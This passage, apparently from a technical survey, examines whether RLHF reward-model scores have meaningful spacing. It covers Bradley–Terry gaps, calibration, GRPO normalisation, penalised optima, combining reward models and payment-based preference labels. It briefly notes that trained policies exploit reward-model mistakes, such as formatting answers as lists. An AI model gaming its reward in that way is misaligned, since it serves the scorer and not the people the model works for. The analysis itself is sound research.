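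Even once the zero point is settled for every prompt, scores for different prompts share a unit only if labellers' judgements are equally noisy throughout. Sun and colleagues explicitly assume this for all prompts, responses and labellers, but the labels are not enough to confirm it. Suppose two tax answers differ twice as much in value as two recipes do, but labellers' judgements of the tax answers are also twice as noisy. The fitted gap is then the same for both pairs.

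*InfAlign* (2024) shows that the spacing of scores varies between prompts. It used a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness data to score 100 responses to each of ten prompts, then compared each response's score with its rank among the 100. The relationship differed from prompt to prompt, so the same score gap can separate many responses on one prompt and few on another. The responses may vary more in quality on some prompts than on others, or the unit may change between prompts, and we cannot tell which from the scores alone.

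### What the convergence theorem requires

Sun and colleagues prove that a reward model can in principle recover the true reward gaps from one label per pair. They assume that the labels follow the Bradley–Terry formula, that pairs with near-certain outcomes are rare, and that the true reward is a smooth function of a known embedding (the list of numbers with which a language model represents a prompt and response). Training must also come close to the best network of a suitable size. Under these conditions, the error in the predicted choice probabilities shrinks as the dataset grows, and so does the error in the gaps over most of the embedding space.

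The guaranteed rate is very slow when embeddings are long. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound on the error shrinks in proportion to

n^(−s/(s + d)),

where n is the number of labels, d is the length of the embedding, and s is larger for smoother reward functions and when near-certain pairs are rarer. If s = 4 and d = 10, halving the bound takes about 11 times as many labels. If d = 4,096, it takes more than 10³⁰⁰ times as many. Real rewards may depend on only a few directions in the embedding, which would make them much easier to learn, but the theorem does not assume this. It shows that sparse labels are no obstacle in the limit, not that a dataset of ordinary size is enough.

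The theorem also implies that the gaps are least reliable when the choice probability p is near 0 or 1. A small error in p produces an error about 1/(p(1 − p)) times as large in the gap. This factor is 4 when p is 50%, 11 at 90% and 101 at 99%. Sun and colleagues therefore recommend comparing responses of similar quality.

Pukdee and colleagues recommend large margins, because a moderate error is then less likely to reverse the order of two responses. They simulated 16 responses to each of 16 prompts and generated one set of labels from the true scores and another from evenly spaced scores in the same order. Models trained on the second set ordered the responses more accurately, particularly when labels were scarce. The two recommendations conflict because close pairs help a developer measure the gaps between responses, while clear-cut pairs help establish their order.

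Even in this small simulation, where the scores lay between −1 and 1, raising the number of labels from 128 to 131,072 cut the typical error only from 0.24 to 0.10. The larger number amounts to more than 60 labels for every pair of responses.

### Aiming only for the right order

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model need only put responses in the same order as their true rewards, a goal they call order consistency, without recovering the gaps. The order is enough to pick the best of several responses, but not to maximise an average score. Labellers need only choose the better response more than half the time on every pair for enough labels to reveal the order, whatever the link function. Sun and colleagues also state the goal for responses to different prompts, but same-prompt labels cannot establish that order.

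The formal guarantee for finite error is much weaker than this simple argument. With its main error parameter set to 5%, it ensures the right order for at most 80% of pairs, and only if labellers are right at least 97% of the time on nearly all pairs. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the guarantee.

An alternative to the Bradley–Terry model is an ordinary classifier that sees one response at a time and predicts whether it won its comparison. The predicted log-odds of winning serve as the score. If all responses to a prompt are compared with responses drawn from the same pool, better responses win more often, so the scores rank them correctly, but the gaps between scores are not proportional to the Bradley–Terry gaps. Suppose three responses have Bradley–Terry scores of 0, 1 and 4, and each is equally likely to be compared with any of the three, including a copy of itself.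 The classifier's ideal scores are −1.03, −0.30 and 1.46. The second gap is 2.4 times the first, whereas it is three times the first in the Bradley–Terry scores.

To compare the two methods, Sun and colleagues ran more than 12,000 experiments with six language models and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts. An existing "golden" reward model supplied the true scores. Simulated labellers chose the better response with probability σ(β × true score gap), where a higher β means fewer mistakes. Values of β from 0.5 to 10 gave error rates from 38% down to 5%, and the training sets held between 5,000 and 40,000 labels. Each trained reward model scored 500 responses to every test prompt, and the golden model then scored the highest-ranked response.

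The classifiers usually did better, particularly with noisy labels, but Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong. Sun and colleagues suggest that a response's overall chance of winning is easier to learn from noisy labels than its chance of beating each opponent.

The simulated labels followed the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, so the Bradley–Terry model was correct, even though it often lost. A reward model can therefore pick better responses than its rival even if the spacing between its scores is wrong.

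### What a calibration test establishes

Developers can test fitted gaps on new pairs even if each pair has only one label. They collect the pairs for which the model predicts a choice probability of about 80% and count how often labellers chose the predicted winner. If the model is calibrated, this happens about 80% of the time, and the observed rates match its other predictions too. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which sorts predictions into bins and averages the absolute difference between predicted and observed rates, weighting each bin by its number of pairs. *RewardUQ* (2026) also counts every pair a second time with the responses swapped and the label reversed.

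A low calibration error means that score gaps predict held-out agreement on average, but individual gaps can still be wrong. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with weather forecasts. A 30% forecast of rain can be right on average even if it rains on 20% of such days in one season and 40% in another. Likewise, a reward model might give a gap of 1.10, which predicts that 75% of labellers will prefer the higher-scored response, both to pairs where all of them do and to pairs where only half do. If both kinds of pair are equally common, the model is calibrated even though every gap is wrong.

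Calibration also does not make the score gaps reflect differences in value. If labellers reject a misspelt answer and a dangerous medical answer equally reliably, a calibrated model must give both pairs the same gap. Kaufmann and colleagues add that calibration error combines mistakes about the order of responses with mistakes about the distance between them. They propose measuring the correlation between the sizes of the true and predicted utility differences, ignoring which response is better. But real datasets generally lack true utilities, so they can calculate this correlation exactly only in simulations.

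Developers can also improve calibration after training by rescaling the score differences. *WildReward* (2026), which trains reward models on ratings inferred from conversations with users, fits a two-parameter logistic curve to half of a test set and measures calibration on the other half. Larger score differences went with higher accuracy. But good calibration after rescaling supports only the rescaled differences, not the unit of the original scores.

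Even the adjusted unit depends on how developers treat ties. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) multiplies the score gaps from language-model judges by a constant to fit human votes. That constant is 0.56 times as large when each tie counts as half a win for each side as when ties are left out. A gap of 2 becomes 1.12, and the predicted choice probability falls from 88% to 75%, but the ranking hardly changes.

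Thies and colleagues tested the Bradley–Terry reward models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, a benchmark in which one of four responses is correct. Better-calibrated models were usually more accurate, but the rankings by calibration and accuracy did not match perfectly. They matched most closely for safety and staying on topic, and least for mathematics and following precise instructions. The test concerns how often a model finds the correct answer, not how many labellers would agree with it. The formula printed in the paper divides each score by the sum of the four scores, which works only if the scores are exponentiated first. With scores of 3, 1, 1 and 1, it gives the first response 50%, and adding 10 to every score lowers this to 28%. The Bradley–Terry model's extension to four responses gives 71% in both cases.

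Reward models score lower on human preferences than on benchmarks with correct answers. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) compares reward models on several benchmarks, including PPE-P, which uses human preferences. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scores 93.8% on RewardBench but only 56.6% on PPE-P. The highest PPE-P score in the comparison is 68.3%, from a Bradley–Terry model with 27 billion parameters. If that model were calibrated and gave every pair the same score gap, the gap would be only 0.77.

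A reward model's accuracy can be low because labellers disagree with one another. If 75% of labellers prefer the same response in each pair, two labellers chosen at random agree 62.5% of the time, and no model can match more than 75% of the labels on average. A developer who knows how often labellers agree can judge how much of the error comes from the model.

Reward models can also be biased towards responses from particular language models. *CHARM* (2025) compares the win rates implied by reward scores with those expected from Chatbot Arena ratings. Adjusting the reward models to match the ratings reduced the mismatch, including for language models not used in the adjustment. The adjustment corrects an average bias towards a language model's responses, but does not check the score gap between any two of those responses.

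### How uncertain the fitted gaps are

When a single pair is judged repeatedly, the precision of the estimated gap can be calculated with ordinary statistics. If the true choice probability is 75%, the gap is 1.10, and 100 judgements give a 95% interval of about ±0.45. Narrowing the interval to ±0.14 takes 1,000 judgements, or about 19,000 if the choice probability is 99%. With one label per pair, a reward model can reach useful precision only by pooling pairs, so its intervals depend on the features it uses to pool them.

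Li and Xu study this for utilities that are weighted sums of known features. They distinguish two requirements. The questions must be varied enough to determine all the weights, and the answers must conflict enough to keep the estimates finite. Even with good questions, a small set of answers may happen to be separated. Li and Xu derive a number of answers beyond which a unique finite fit exists with high probability. They also show that more answers may be needed before the fit is about as accurate as possible, partly because the estimates are biased in small samples.

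*Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) derives confidence intervals for the gap between two language models on a given prompt. The derivation assumes that the number of models and prompt features stays fixed as the number of comparisons grows. This assumption suits a leaderboard better than a reward model, which has thousands of features and scores responses that nobody has compared.

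Other methods estimate uncertainty by refitting or by checking predictions. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* resamples its comparison records and refits the ratings 200 times to show how much the ratings depend on which comparisons were in the data. *RewardUQ* tests reward models that predict a range for each choice probability, and penalises ranges that lie entirely above or below the observed rate.

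None of these methods makes the fitted gaps correct if the Bradley–Terry model is wrong. In another simulation, Pukdee and colleagues altered the choice probabilities so that no set of Bradley–Terry scores could match them, while keeping the best-fitting scores the same. With 131,072 labels, the learned scores were within about 0.07 of those best-fitting scores. The predicted choice probabilities were still off by an average of 6.6 percentage points, compared with 2.8 when the labels followed the Bradley–Terry model.

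## Which uses of reward scores need equal intervals

Whether badly spaced scores do harm depends on how developers use them. For example, an even scale might score a poor, a middling and a good response to the same prompt as 0, 1 and 2, while a stretched scale scores them as 0, 1 and 5. The order is the same on both scales, so any use that gives different results on them needs more than the order.

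The table groups common uses of reward scores by which changes to the scores leave their results the same. The last column shows what happens in the example when the stretched scale replaces the even one. It assumes a model that gives each of the three responses a third of the time before training.

| Use | Changes to the scores that make no difference | Effect of stretching the scale |
|---|---|---|
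| Picking the best of n samples | Any increasing function, even a different one for each prompt | None |
| Maximising the average score when every policy is possible | Any increasing function, even a different one for each prompt | None |
| Comparing given policies by average score on one prompt | Multiply by a positive constant, add a constant | An even mixture of good and poor goes from a tie with the middling response to a win |
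| Training with a penalty of fixed weight | Add a constant for each prompt | The good response's share rises from 66.5% to 97.6% |
| Normalising scores in groups of two | Any increasing function, even a different one for each prompt | None |
| Normalising scores in larger groups | Multiply by a positive constant and add a constant, both free for each prompt | Training goes from neutral about the middling response to discouraging it |
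| Averaging over prompts | Multiply all scores by one positive constant, add a constant for each prompt | Stretching one prompt's scores can change which model wins |
| Adding several reward models | Multiply all scores by one positive constant, add a constant for each model and prompt | The winner can change from the middling response to the good one |

### When the order is enough

Order consistency, which Sun and colleagues aim for, is enough for a developer who samples several responses and returns the highest-scoring one. With four samples, the chance that at least one is the good response is 1 − (2/3)⁴, or 80%, on either scale.

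Maximising the average score also needs only the order of the scores if the policy is unrestricted. The average is highest when the policy always gives the highest-scoring response. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) states this result and adds that such a policy ignores minority preferences.

Real training doesn't have this freedom, because one network has to answer every prompt and developers limit how far it may change. They then have to choose between imperfect policies, and the spacing of the scores can affect which one they choose. A policy that gives the good response 40% of the time and the poor one otherwise averages 0.8 on the even scale, below the middling response's 1, but it averages 2 on the stretched scale.

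### The optimum under a penalty

With the usual RLHF penalty, the developer looks for the policy π that, for one prompt, maximises

Σ π(y) r(y) − τ Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π₀(y)],

where the sums run over all responses y, r(y) is the score, π₀ is the reference model and τ is the penalty weight. The solution is

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/τ) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π₀(y) exp(r(y)/τ) over all responses and makes the probabilities add up to 1.

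To see why, take the logarithm of the solution and rearrange it as r(y) = τ log[π*(y)/π₀(y)] + τ log Z. Putting this into the objective in place of r(y) makes π₀ cancel and leaves

τ log Z − τ Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π*(y)].

The first term doesn't depend on π. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of π from π*, which is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same. The objective is therefore highest at π*.

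In the example, π₀ is one third for every response, so it cancels. With τ = 1, the even scale gives the responses weights of 1, 2.72 and 7.39 (e raised to each score), so the good response gets 7.39/11.11, or 66.5%. The stretched scale gives weights of 1, 2.72 and 148.4, and the good response gets 97.6%.

Adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores multiplies every weight by the same number, which cancels. Doubling the scores makes no difference if the developer also doubles τ, because the formula uses the scores only through r(y)/τ. Adjusting τ can therefore compensate for a change in the scores' unit, but not for a curved transformation. If scores r with penalty weight τ and scores s with penalty weight τ′ lead to the same policy, then r(y)/τ and s(y)/τ′ differ only by a constant, so s is a linear transformation of r. On the stretched scale, for instance, raising τ to 3.23 brings the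 good response back to 66.5%, but the middling response then gets 19% and the poor one 14%, compared with 24% and 9% on the even scale.

The spacing matters most when the penalty is moderate. At τ = 0.1 the good response gets more than 99.99% on both scales, and at τ = 100 it gets about 34% on both.

### Normalising scores within a group

Some training methods remove the unit of the scores. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training raises or lowers a response's probability. Group-relative methods are now the default for fine-tuning language models with reinforcement learning, according to *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues,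 2026).

If a group contains each of the three responses once, their advantages are −1.22, 0 and 1.22 on the even scale and −0.93, −0.46 and 1.39 on the stretched one. Normalisation removes differences in zero point and unit but not the uneven spacing, so training on the stretched scale makes the middle response less likely.

Groups of two are an exception because only the order of their scores matters. Vojnovic and Yun (2025) show in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* that the better response in such a group always gets +1 and the worse one −1, however far apart their scores are. Leaving aside the penalty, training on these groups maximises the chance that the policy's response beats one from its previous version.

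In large groups, dividing by the standard deviation gives each prompt its own unit. A prompt with scores of 0, 1 and 2 then has the same influence as one with scores of 0, 0.01 and 0.02. This protects training if the reward model's unit varies arbitrarily between prompts. But if the gaps do measure value, the division hides that the first prompt matters a hundred times as much as the second. Dr. GRPO, a variant that Gao and colleagues also discuss, subtracts the average without dividing, which keeps a common unit across prompts.

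A developer could also replace each score with the share of responses in the group that the response beats. These shares always add up to the same total, so no policy can raise their average. Gao and colleagues show that GRPO still trains on them, because it rewards each response for doing better than the rest of its group. They treat this as a departure from the group's objective, but it suits a developer who only wants to beat the current policy more often.

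### One unit for all prompts

Averaging over prompts requires an interval scale for each prompt and the same unit across prompts. Suppose model A gives a good recipe and poor tax advice, while model B gives a middling recipe and good tax advice. If poor, middling and good answers score 0, 1 and 2 on both prompts, B wins by 3 to 2 in total. If the recipe scores are tripled, A wins by 6 to 5, even though the ratios of the gaps between recipes are unchanged.

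Whitfill and Slocum prove how much freedom the scores have in this setting. They consider a developer's preferences between whole models, where a model assigns each prompt a probability distribution over responses. The developer can compare any two models, and the comparisons are transitive and continuous. They also satisfy independence, which means that if A is better than B, mixing each with the same third model in the same proportions doesn't reverse the order. Whitfill and Slocum show that such a developer ranks models by a total

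U(π) = Σ π(y | x) r(x, y),

where the sum runs over all prompts x and responses y. Their proof uses a theorem about decisions under uncertainty, with prompts in the role of possible states of the world.

Their uniqueness theorem concerns two sets of scores, r and s. They represent the same preferences between models if and only if

r(x, y) = a × s(x, y) + b(x),

where a is one positive constant for all prompts and b(x) can differ from prompt to prompt.

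To prove this, let U and V be a model's totals under r and s. If both totals rank all models identically, some increasing function f turns V into U. Consider a mixture that uses one model with probability λ and another with probability 1 − λ on every prompt. Its total is the corresponding weighted average of the two models' totals, under both r and s, so f must preserve weighted averages. Only straight-line functions do this, so U = aV + c. The total of r(x, y) − a × s(x, y) is therefore the same for every model. Changing a model's response to one prompt can't alter that total, so r(x, y) − a × s(x, y) depends only on the prompt x. Conversely, adding b(x) shifts every model's total equally, and multiplying by a positive constant keeps the totals in order.

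Independence is a strong assumption here because it implies that the value of an answer to one prompt doesn't depend on how the model answers other prompts. If a developer wants the model to give the same advice to two people who word a question differently, no such total represents the developer's preferences.

### What error-free labels cannot settle

Whitfill and Slocum's main theorem is that no algorithm can pick the best model for every possible preference and every set of available models if it uses only labels of which of two responses to a prompt is better, even when every label is correct.

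The proof needs only two models, such as A and B above. One developer cares more about recipes and prefers A, while another cares more about tax advice and prefers B. They agree about which response to each prompt is better, so their labels are identical. Any algorithm must therefore choose the same model for both, and that choice is wrong for one of them.

The two developers can agree on the order of the responses and also have the same preferences between gambles over the responses to each prompt, and so share an interval scale for each prompt. The argument therefore applies even to an algorithm that is given the exact spacing between responses to each prompt, if nothing connects the units of different prompts.

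But the theorem assumes that a pair would get the same label every time. If labellers make errors, their error rates can provide information that order alone does not. Suppose labellers follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with score gaps equal to differences in value. Labellers who value recipes three times as much would then choose the good recipe over the middling one 95% of the time instead of 73%. The two developers' data would differ, so the proof would no longer apply. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), which catalogues the reward transformations that different kinds of data cannot rule out, also shows that noisy comparisons rule out more transformations than noise-free ones.

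Wang, Liu and Jin give an algorithm that learns from choice frequencies. People compare a new response with a fixed baseline many times, and the algorithm converts the win rate into a score gap using the inverse of the link function. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm then uses that gap as a reward. The comparisons are skipped if all the reward functions that fit the earlier answers nearly agree about the new response. Wang, Liu and Jin prove that this method finds a nearly optimal policy from a limited number of comparisons if the link function is known and steep enough everywhere.

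For a language model, this solution requires the same link function on every prompt, which makes labellers' errors the common unit. Whitfill and Slocum reject that unit and propose asking labellers how much money an improvement is worth.

The theorem also requires the algorithm to succeed for every set of available models. If one model is at least as good as the others on every prompt, the order is enough to find it. But trade-offs seem to be common in training. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples while training a model with DPO, and the loss rose on 27% of them even though the average loss fell. A higher loss doesn't necessarily mean a worse answer, since some labels are wrong, but training clearly fitted some preferences at the expense of others.

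### Adding several reward models

Developers often add scores for different qualities, which requires matching units between reward models. Suppose the scores in the example measure helpfulness, and a harmlessness model gives 2 to the poor and middling responses and 0 to the good one. The middling response wins on the even scale, where the totals are 2, 3 and 2, but the good response wins on the stretched scale, where they are 2, 3 and 5. The spacing between scores therefore matters even to a developer who only picks the best of n samples, if that developer adds scores from several models.

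A common remedy is to standardise each set of scores. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) does this before combining pass-or-fail checks with reward-model scores, using means and standard deviations estimated from the initial model's responses. This stops the scores with the largest numbers from dominating. But how much one score counts relative to another then depends on how much the responses vary, not on how much each quality matters. If half the initial responses fail a safety check, standardising puts a pass and a fail 2 units apart. If only 1% fail, it puts them about 10 units apart, although a failure is equally harmful in both cases.

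*MPO* (2025) subtracts a constant, τ log Z, from each reward model's scores for a prompt. Without this step, a reward model whose scores are always lowest would control the result of max–min training, which maximizes the lowest of several scores. *MPO* describes the outcome as a shared scale, but subtracting a constant can't make a one-point difference on one reward model equal to a one-point difference on another.

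### A useful signal instead of a true scale

One could object that training needs only a useful signal, whether or not the intervals between scores are equal. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) provide evidence on both sides in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* They prove that as reward variance (the variance of the scores over the current policy's responses) falls, the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to that variance to the power −1/3.

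Suppose a policy gives the middling and good responses equally often and never gives the poor one. If the poor, middling and good responses score −1, 0 and 1, the variance is 0.25. Raising the middling score to 0.99 keeps the order the same but reduces the variance to 0.000025 and makes the lower bound on training time about 22 times as high. For a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each response, Razin and colleagues also prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can make training arbitrarily slower than one that ranks almost every pair wrongly.

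Scores that rank responses correctly are therefore not always a useful training signal. But their experiments, with models of up to 8 billion parameters, also support the objection. Training on a proxy reward model sometimes worked better than training on the true reward, if the proxy's scores varied more. The best spacing of scores for fast learning may therefore differ from the spacing of the responses' actual values. However, fast learning can still lead to a policy that the developer doesn't want. In the example, the stretched scale has seven times the variance of the even one, and the optimal policy under the penalty gives the middling response less than 2% of the time on the stretched scale.

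In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) deliberately change the spacing between scores because, they argue, Bradley–Terry scores "don't automatically correspond to utilities". Suppose two responses beat an acceptable reference response 99% and 99.9% of the time. A person would hardly care which one they got, but their scores differ by 2.3. With τ = 1, training therefore multiplies the odds of giving the better one over the other by 10.

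Their solution replaces each score r with

u = log σ(r − r₀),

where r₀ is the score of a reference response to the same prompt. Since σ(r − r₀) is the probability of beating the reference response, the factor of 10 becomes 0.999/0.99, or 1.01. The transformed score rises almost as fast as r for responses well below the reference and levels off above it. If the middling response is the reference in the example, the good response gets 49% on the even scale and 56% on the stretched one, instead of 66.5% and 97.6%. Errors in the spacing of good responses then do less damage.

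Because of the curve, each prompt's arbitrary zero affects training. Without subtracting r₀, adding 10 to all three scores would put them on the flat part of the curve, and the policy would hardly move from the reference model. Subtracting 10 would put them where the curve is nearly straight, so the transformation would change almost nothing. In an ablation on helpfulness, subtracting r₀ alone had no effect, and using the curve without subtracting r₀ gave worse results than the raw scores.

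Wang, Nagpal and colleagues trained a small language model on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, using a range of penalty weights. At every distance from the initial model, training on the transformed scores led to higher win rates than training on the raw ones, as judged by both a larger reward model and a language model. Both sets of scores rank the responses to a prompt identically, and a change of unit is unlikely to explain the improvement because the comparison covered a range of penalty weights. The improvement is therefore good evidence that the spacing of scores matters in practice. It is weaker evidence that the new spacing measures value, because the transformation also reduces the reward for exploiting the reward model's mistakes. For example, models trained on the transformed scores relied less on formatting answers as lists or telling people to consult a professional.

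The same transformation also makes it meaningful to add scores. Suppose one response beats the helpfulness reference 90% of the time and the harmlessness reference 90% of the time, while another beats them 45% and 99% of the time. Their raw scores have the same total. Adding the transformed scores is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, which favours the more balanced first response, with 0.81 against 0.45. If the two judgements are independent, each product is the probability that the response is good enough in both respects. The units match because the developer has chosen that goal, not because anyone has measured how much helpfulness is worth in terms of harmlessness.

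*InfAlign* discards the reward model's spacing. It replaces each response's score with the share of the reference model's responses that it beats, counting ties as half. If the reference model gives the three responses equally often, they score 0.17, 0.50 and 0.83, whatever their original scale. The average of these shares is the policy's win rate against the reference model, so a developer who wants to maximise that win rate needs only the order of the rewards, even with a penalty. But the spacing now depends on how often the reference model gives each response. If it gave the poor response 10% of the time, the middling one 30% and the good one 60%, the scores would be 0.05, 0.25 and 0.70, and the upper gap would be more than twice the lower one.

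The best transformation also depends on how people will use the trained model. For instance, if a developer plans to sample several responses and keep the best, occasional excellent responses matter more than a high average. *InfAlign* derives transformations for this and similar uses, and in its experiments they raised win rates by 3–8% over other training methods.

### Matching how often people choose each response

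The Bradley–Terry spacing is right by definition for one goal, making a policy give responses as often as people would choose them. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) set this goal in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* for prompts that have no single correct answer. If 51% of people prefer coffee to tea, a policy that maximises the average score always suggests coffee, while a preference-matching policy suggests it 51% of the time. With more than two responses, the target probability of y is exp(r(y)) divided by the sum of exp(r) over all responses, which extends the Bradley–Terry formula.

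This target is the penalised optimum when τ = 1 and the reference model is uniform. So if the scores on the even scale are right, the good response's 66.5% is also the share of people who would pick it from the three. The scores need the right unit as well as the right spacing, because doubling them would raise that share to 86.7%. But they don't have to measure value, because the policy only has to reproduce people's choices.

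Standard RLHF doesn't match people's preference proportions because its reference model isn't uniform. If people prefer A to B by 70% to 30% and the reference model gives A 90% of the time, the optimal policy under the penalty gives A 95.5% of the time at τ = 1 and almost never gives B at τ = 0.1. Xiao and colleagues prove that exact matching requires replacing the usual penalty with a bonus of −log π(y), apart from terms that don't affect the optimum. The average of this bonus is the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its responses are.

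Nearly all possible strings of words are meaningless, and applying the bonus directly to text encourages the model to spread its probability over them. Perplexity, which is usually lower for more natural text, reached 2,344 for a model with 1.3 billion parameters, compared with about 7 under standard RLHF. Applying the matching goal only to natural-looking responses avoided this problem. Measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, this version brought two language models 29% and 41% closer to the target than standard RLHF did.

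The target also depends on what counts as a separate response. If the good response had two equally good wordings, each with a score of 2, the formula would give them 80% together instead of 66.5%, although people would have no new reason to choose that answer. The usual penalty avoids this if the two wordings split the probability the reference model would otherwise give to one.

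## Collecting preference strength directly

Binary labels leave out preference strength. Several research groups have tried to collect it by asking labellers or by inferring it from other data, such as how quickly they choose. The table shows what each method could identify if its main assumption held.

| Method | What labellers do | What it could identify | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to pay | State the most they would pay for the better response | Gaps in money, with one unit for all prompts | Every dollar is worth the same |
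| Graded labels | Choose a phrase such as "slightly better" | Gaps relative to the boundaries between phrases | The phrases mean the same for every prompt |
| Response times | Choose as usual while software records the time | The order of the gaps | Faster choices mean larger gaps |
| Agreement | Judge the same pair separately | The order of the gaps | More agreement means a larger gap |
| Easier pair | Say which of two pairs is easier to judge | The order of the gaps | Easier pairs have larger gaps |

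The order of the gaps between scores provides less information than an interval scale, although it approaches one as the responses become more varied. Most tests of these methods measure accuracy, and strength data can improve accuracy without making the spacing of the scores correct.

### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum proved that even error-free binary labels cannot always reveal the best model. They propose asking labellers to rank two responses to a prompt and state the most they would pay to get the better one instead of the worse.

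Training then fits scores by minimising the squared differences between their gaps and the stated amounts, which requires no link function. Suppose a labeller would pay $1 to replace a poor recipe with a middling one, $2 to replace the middling one with a good one, and $6 for better tax advice. These amounts determine the spacing of the recipes and give recipes and tax advice a common unit. Whitfill and Slocum prove that, with accurate amounts for every pair, maximising the average fitted score selects the best available model.

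The amounts should also add up, so the same labeller should pay $3 to go straight from the poor recipe to the good one. A developer could test this by asking for all three amounts. If they added up, the developer would have a reason to compare scores by subtraction, which choices alone do not provide.

The proof assumes that each dollar is worth the same to a labeller, however much they have already spent. That is reasonable for small sums but not for large ones. Suppose a labeller has $100, and the value of money to them rises with the logarithm of the amount they have. If they would pay $39 for one improvement, they would pay only $63 for another that is twice as valuable.

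A dollar matters less to a rich labeller than to a poor one, so Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeller's amounts by their standard deviation. This reduces the effect of wealth, but it could also hide real differences in how much the improvements matter. If one labeller saw mostly medical questions and another mostly trivia, rescaling would make the two sets of improvements look equally important. For part of the data, labellers instead took one improvement as worth 1 and stated the value of others relative to it. This avoids assumptions about how much a dollar matters to each labeller, but relies on people's ability to judge ratios.

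The labellers did not actually pay the amounts they stated. Whitfill and Slocum cite research in experimental economics that found hypothetical and real payments do not differ much. If labellers exaggerated every amount by the same factor, only the unit would change. Exaggerating some amounts more than others would distort the spacing, for instance if labellers named a large sum for a correct drug dose because it seemed the responsible answer. They earned about $15 an hour, plus bonuses for agreement that gave them a reason to guess what others would say.

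The resulting dataset, CardinalPrefs, contains over 25,000 pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena and Anthropic's data. Five people labelled the pairs, with one person per pair in the training data. They reported that stating an amount took roughly 6–10% longer than giving a binary label. On a small set of pairs that several labellers judged, they agreed about 67% of the time.

In a pair with a high rescaled value of 6.34, one response lists common data structures and the other is only a spreadsheet error message. In a pair with a value of 0.13, both responses explain the term "nuclear family" adequately, but one is more formal and informative. These values look sensible, but choice frequencies would probably rank the two pairs in the same order, since hardly anyone would choose the error message. A harder test would use the misspelt answer and the dangerous medical answer, which labellers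 should reject equally reliably but for very different sums.

### What the payments improved

A model trained on payments predicted the payments for held-out pairs with 55.92% lower squared error than a model trained on binary labels. Whitfill and Slocum conclude that payments contain information about preference strength that the Bradley–Terry model misses. But squared error penalises differences in unit as well as wrong spacing. If three payments are $1, $2 and $3, a model with gaps of 2, 4 and 6 has exactly the right spacing but an average squared error of 4.67. A model that gives every pair a gap of 2 has learned nothing about relative strength, but its average squared error is only 0.67.

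Whitfill and Slocum rescaled the payments to match the standard deviation of Bradley–Terry gaps, which reduces this problem. However, training on squared error also makes a model predict smaller gaps when it is uncertain. Suppose two models track relative strength equally well, each with a correlation of 0.3 between its gaps and the payments. If one shrinks its predictions by the amount that minimises squared error, and the other's gaps have 1.4 times the standard deviation of the payments, the first has 57% lower squared error. Comparing the models' correlations with the payments would show whether the payments had improved the spacing.

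Whitfill and Slocum also plot the payments for all pairs and find that their distribution is more peaked than a logistic distribution, with thinner tails. They present this as evidence against the Bradley–Terry model. But the logistic curve in that model describes the noise in repeated judgements of one pair. The model doesn't restrict how gaps vary from pair to pair, which depends on the responses the developer selects. If every pair had a gap of exactly 1, the gaps would have no spread, and the labels could still follow the Bradley–Terry formula.

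Another experiment gives stronger evidence for payments. Whitfill and Slocum used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for labellers to say which model they preferred overall. They then trained a mixture of the two models on either binary labels or payments. The mixture trained on payments favoured the preferred model in 90.27% of 401 cases, compared with 83.29% for binary labels. If the labeller was indifferent, favouring either model counted as correct.

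If each model gives one response per prompt, training on binary labels favours the model that wins on at least two prompts, while training on payments favours the model with the higher total value. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases. The published percentages imply that labellers were indifferent in 12 of these and preferred the model favoured by payments in 32 of the other 36.

Payments therefore contain information about trade-offs between prompts that single binary labels lack. The experiment does not compare payments with choice frequencies, which would require repeated labels for each pair. Whitfill and Slocum also expanded this version of the experiment because its pilot results looked promising, so the difference may be inflated if the 401 cases include the pilot. If the same people priced the improvements and compared the models, they may have made the comparison by adding up their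 prices.

The benefit was less clear for a language model, Mistral 7B, trained on CardinalPrefs. The version trained on payments agreed with labellers on 51.6% of held-out pairs, and the version trained on binary labels on 51.1%, both close to chance. Weighting each pair by its payment widened the difference to 56.7% versus 52.8%. The payment-trained version did better on pairs that differed in substance (47.2% versus 44.8%) but worse on pairs that differed in style (55.6% versus 66.7%).

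The payment-trained version also had the higher weighted accuracy at two other settings of the penalty for moving away from the initial model. But its accuracy ranged from 28% to 76% across the three settings, so a four-point lead at one of them is weak evidence. In a simulation where a reward model supplied exact preference strengths, training on them gave a 50% higher average reward than training only on which response was better. Accurate strength data would therefore be valuable, but people's stated payments may be much less accurate.

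### Labels such as "slightly better"

Labellers can also describe preference strength in words. For the dataset in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), three to five people usually judged each pair of responses, saying whether one was slightly better, better or much better than the other. They could not call the responses equal, but they could say that neither was valid.

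Agreement between labellers was initially 0.489, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar labels for each pair, averaged them, and discarded pairs whose remaining labels were far apart or averaged close to zero. Agreement rose to 0.878, but much of this increase comes from removing the labels that disagreed. The filtering also removes many close pairs, whose choice frequencies are particularly useful for measuring gaps.

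To train on these labels, developers have to turn the phrases into numbers. The simplest methods fix the numbers in advance:

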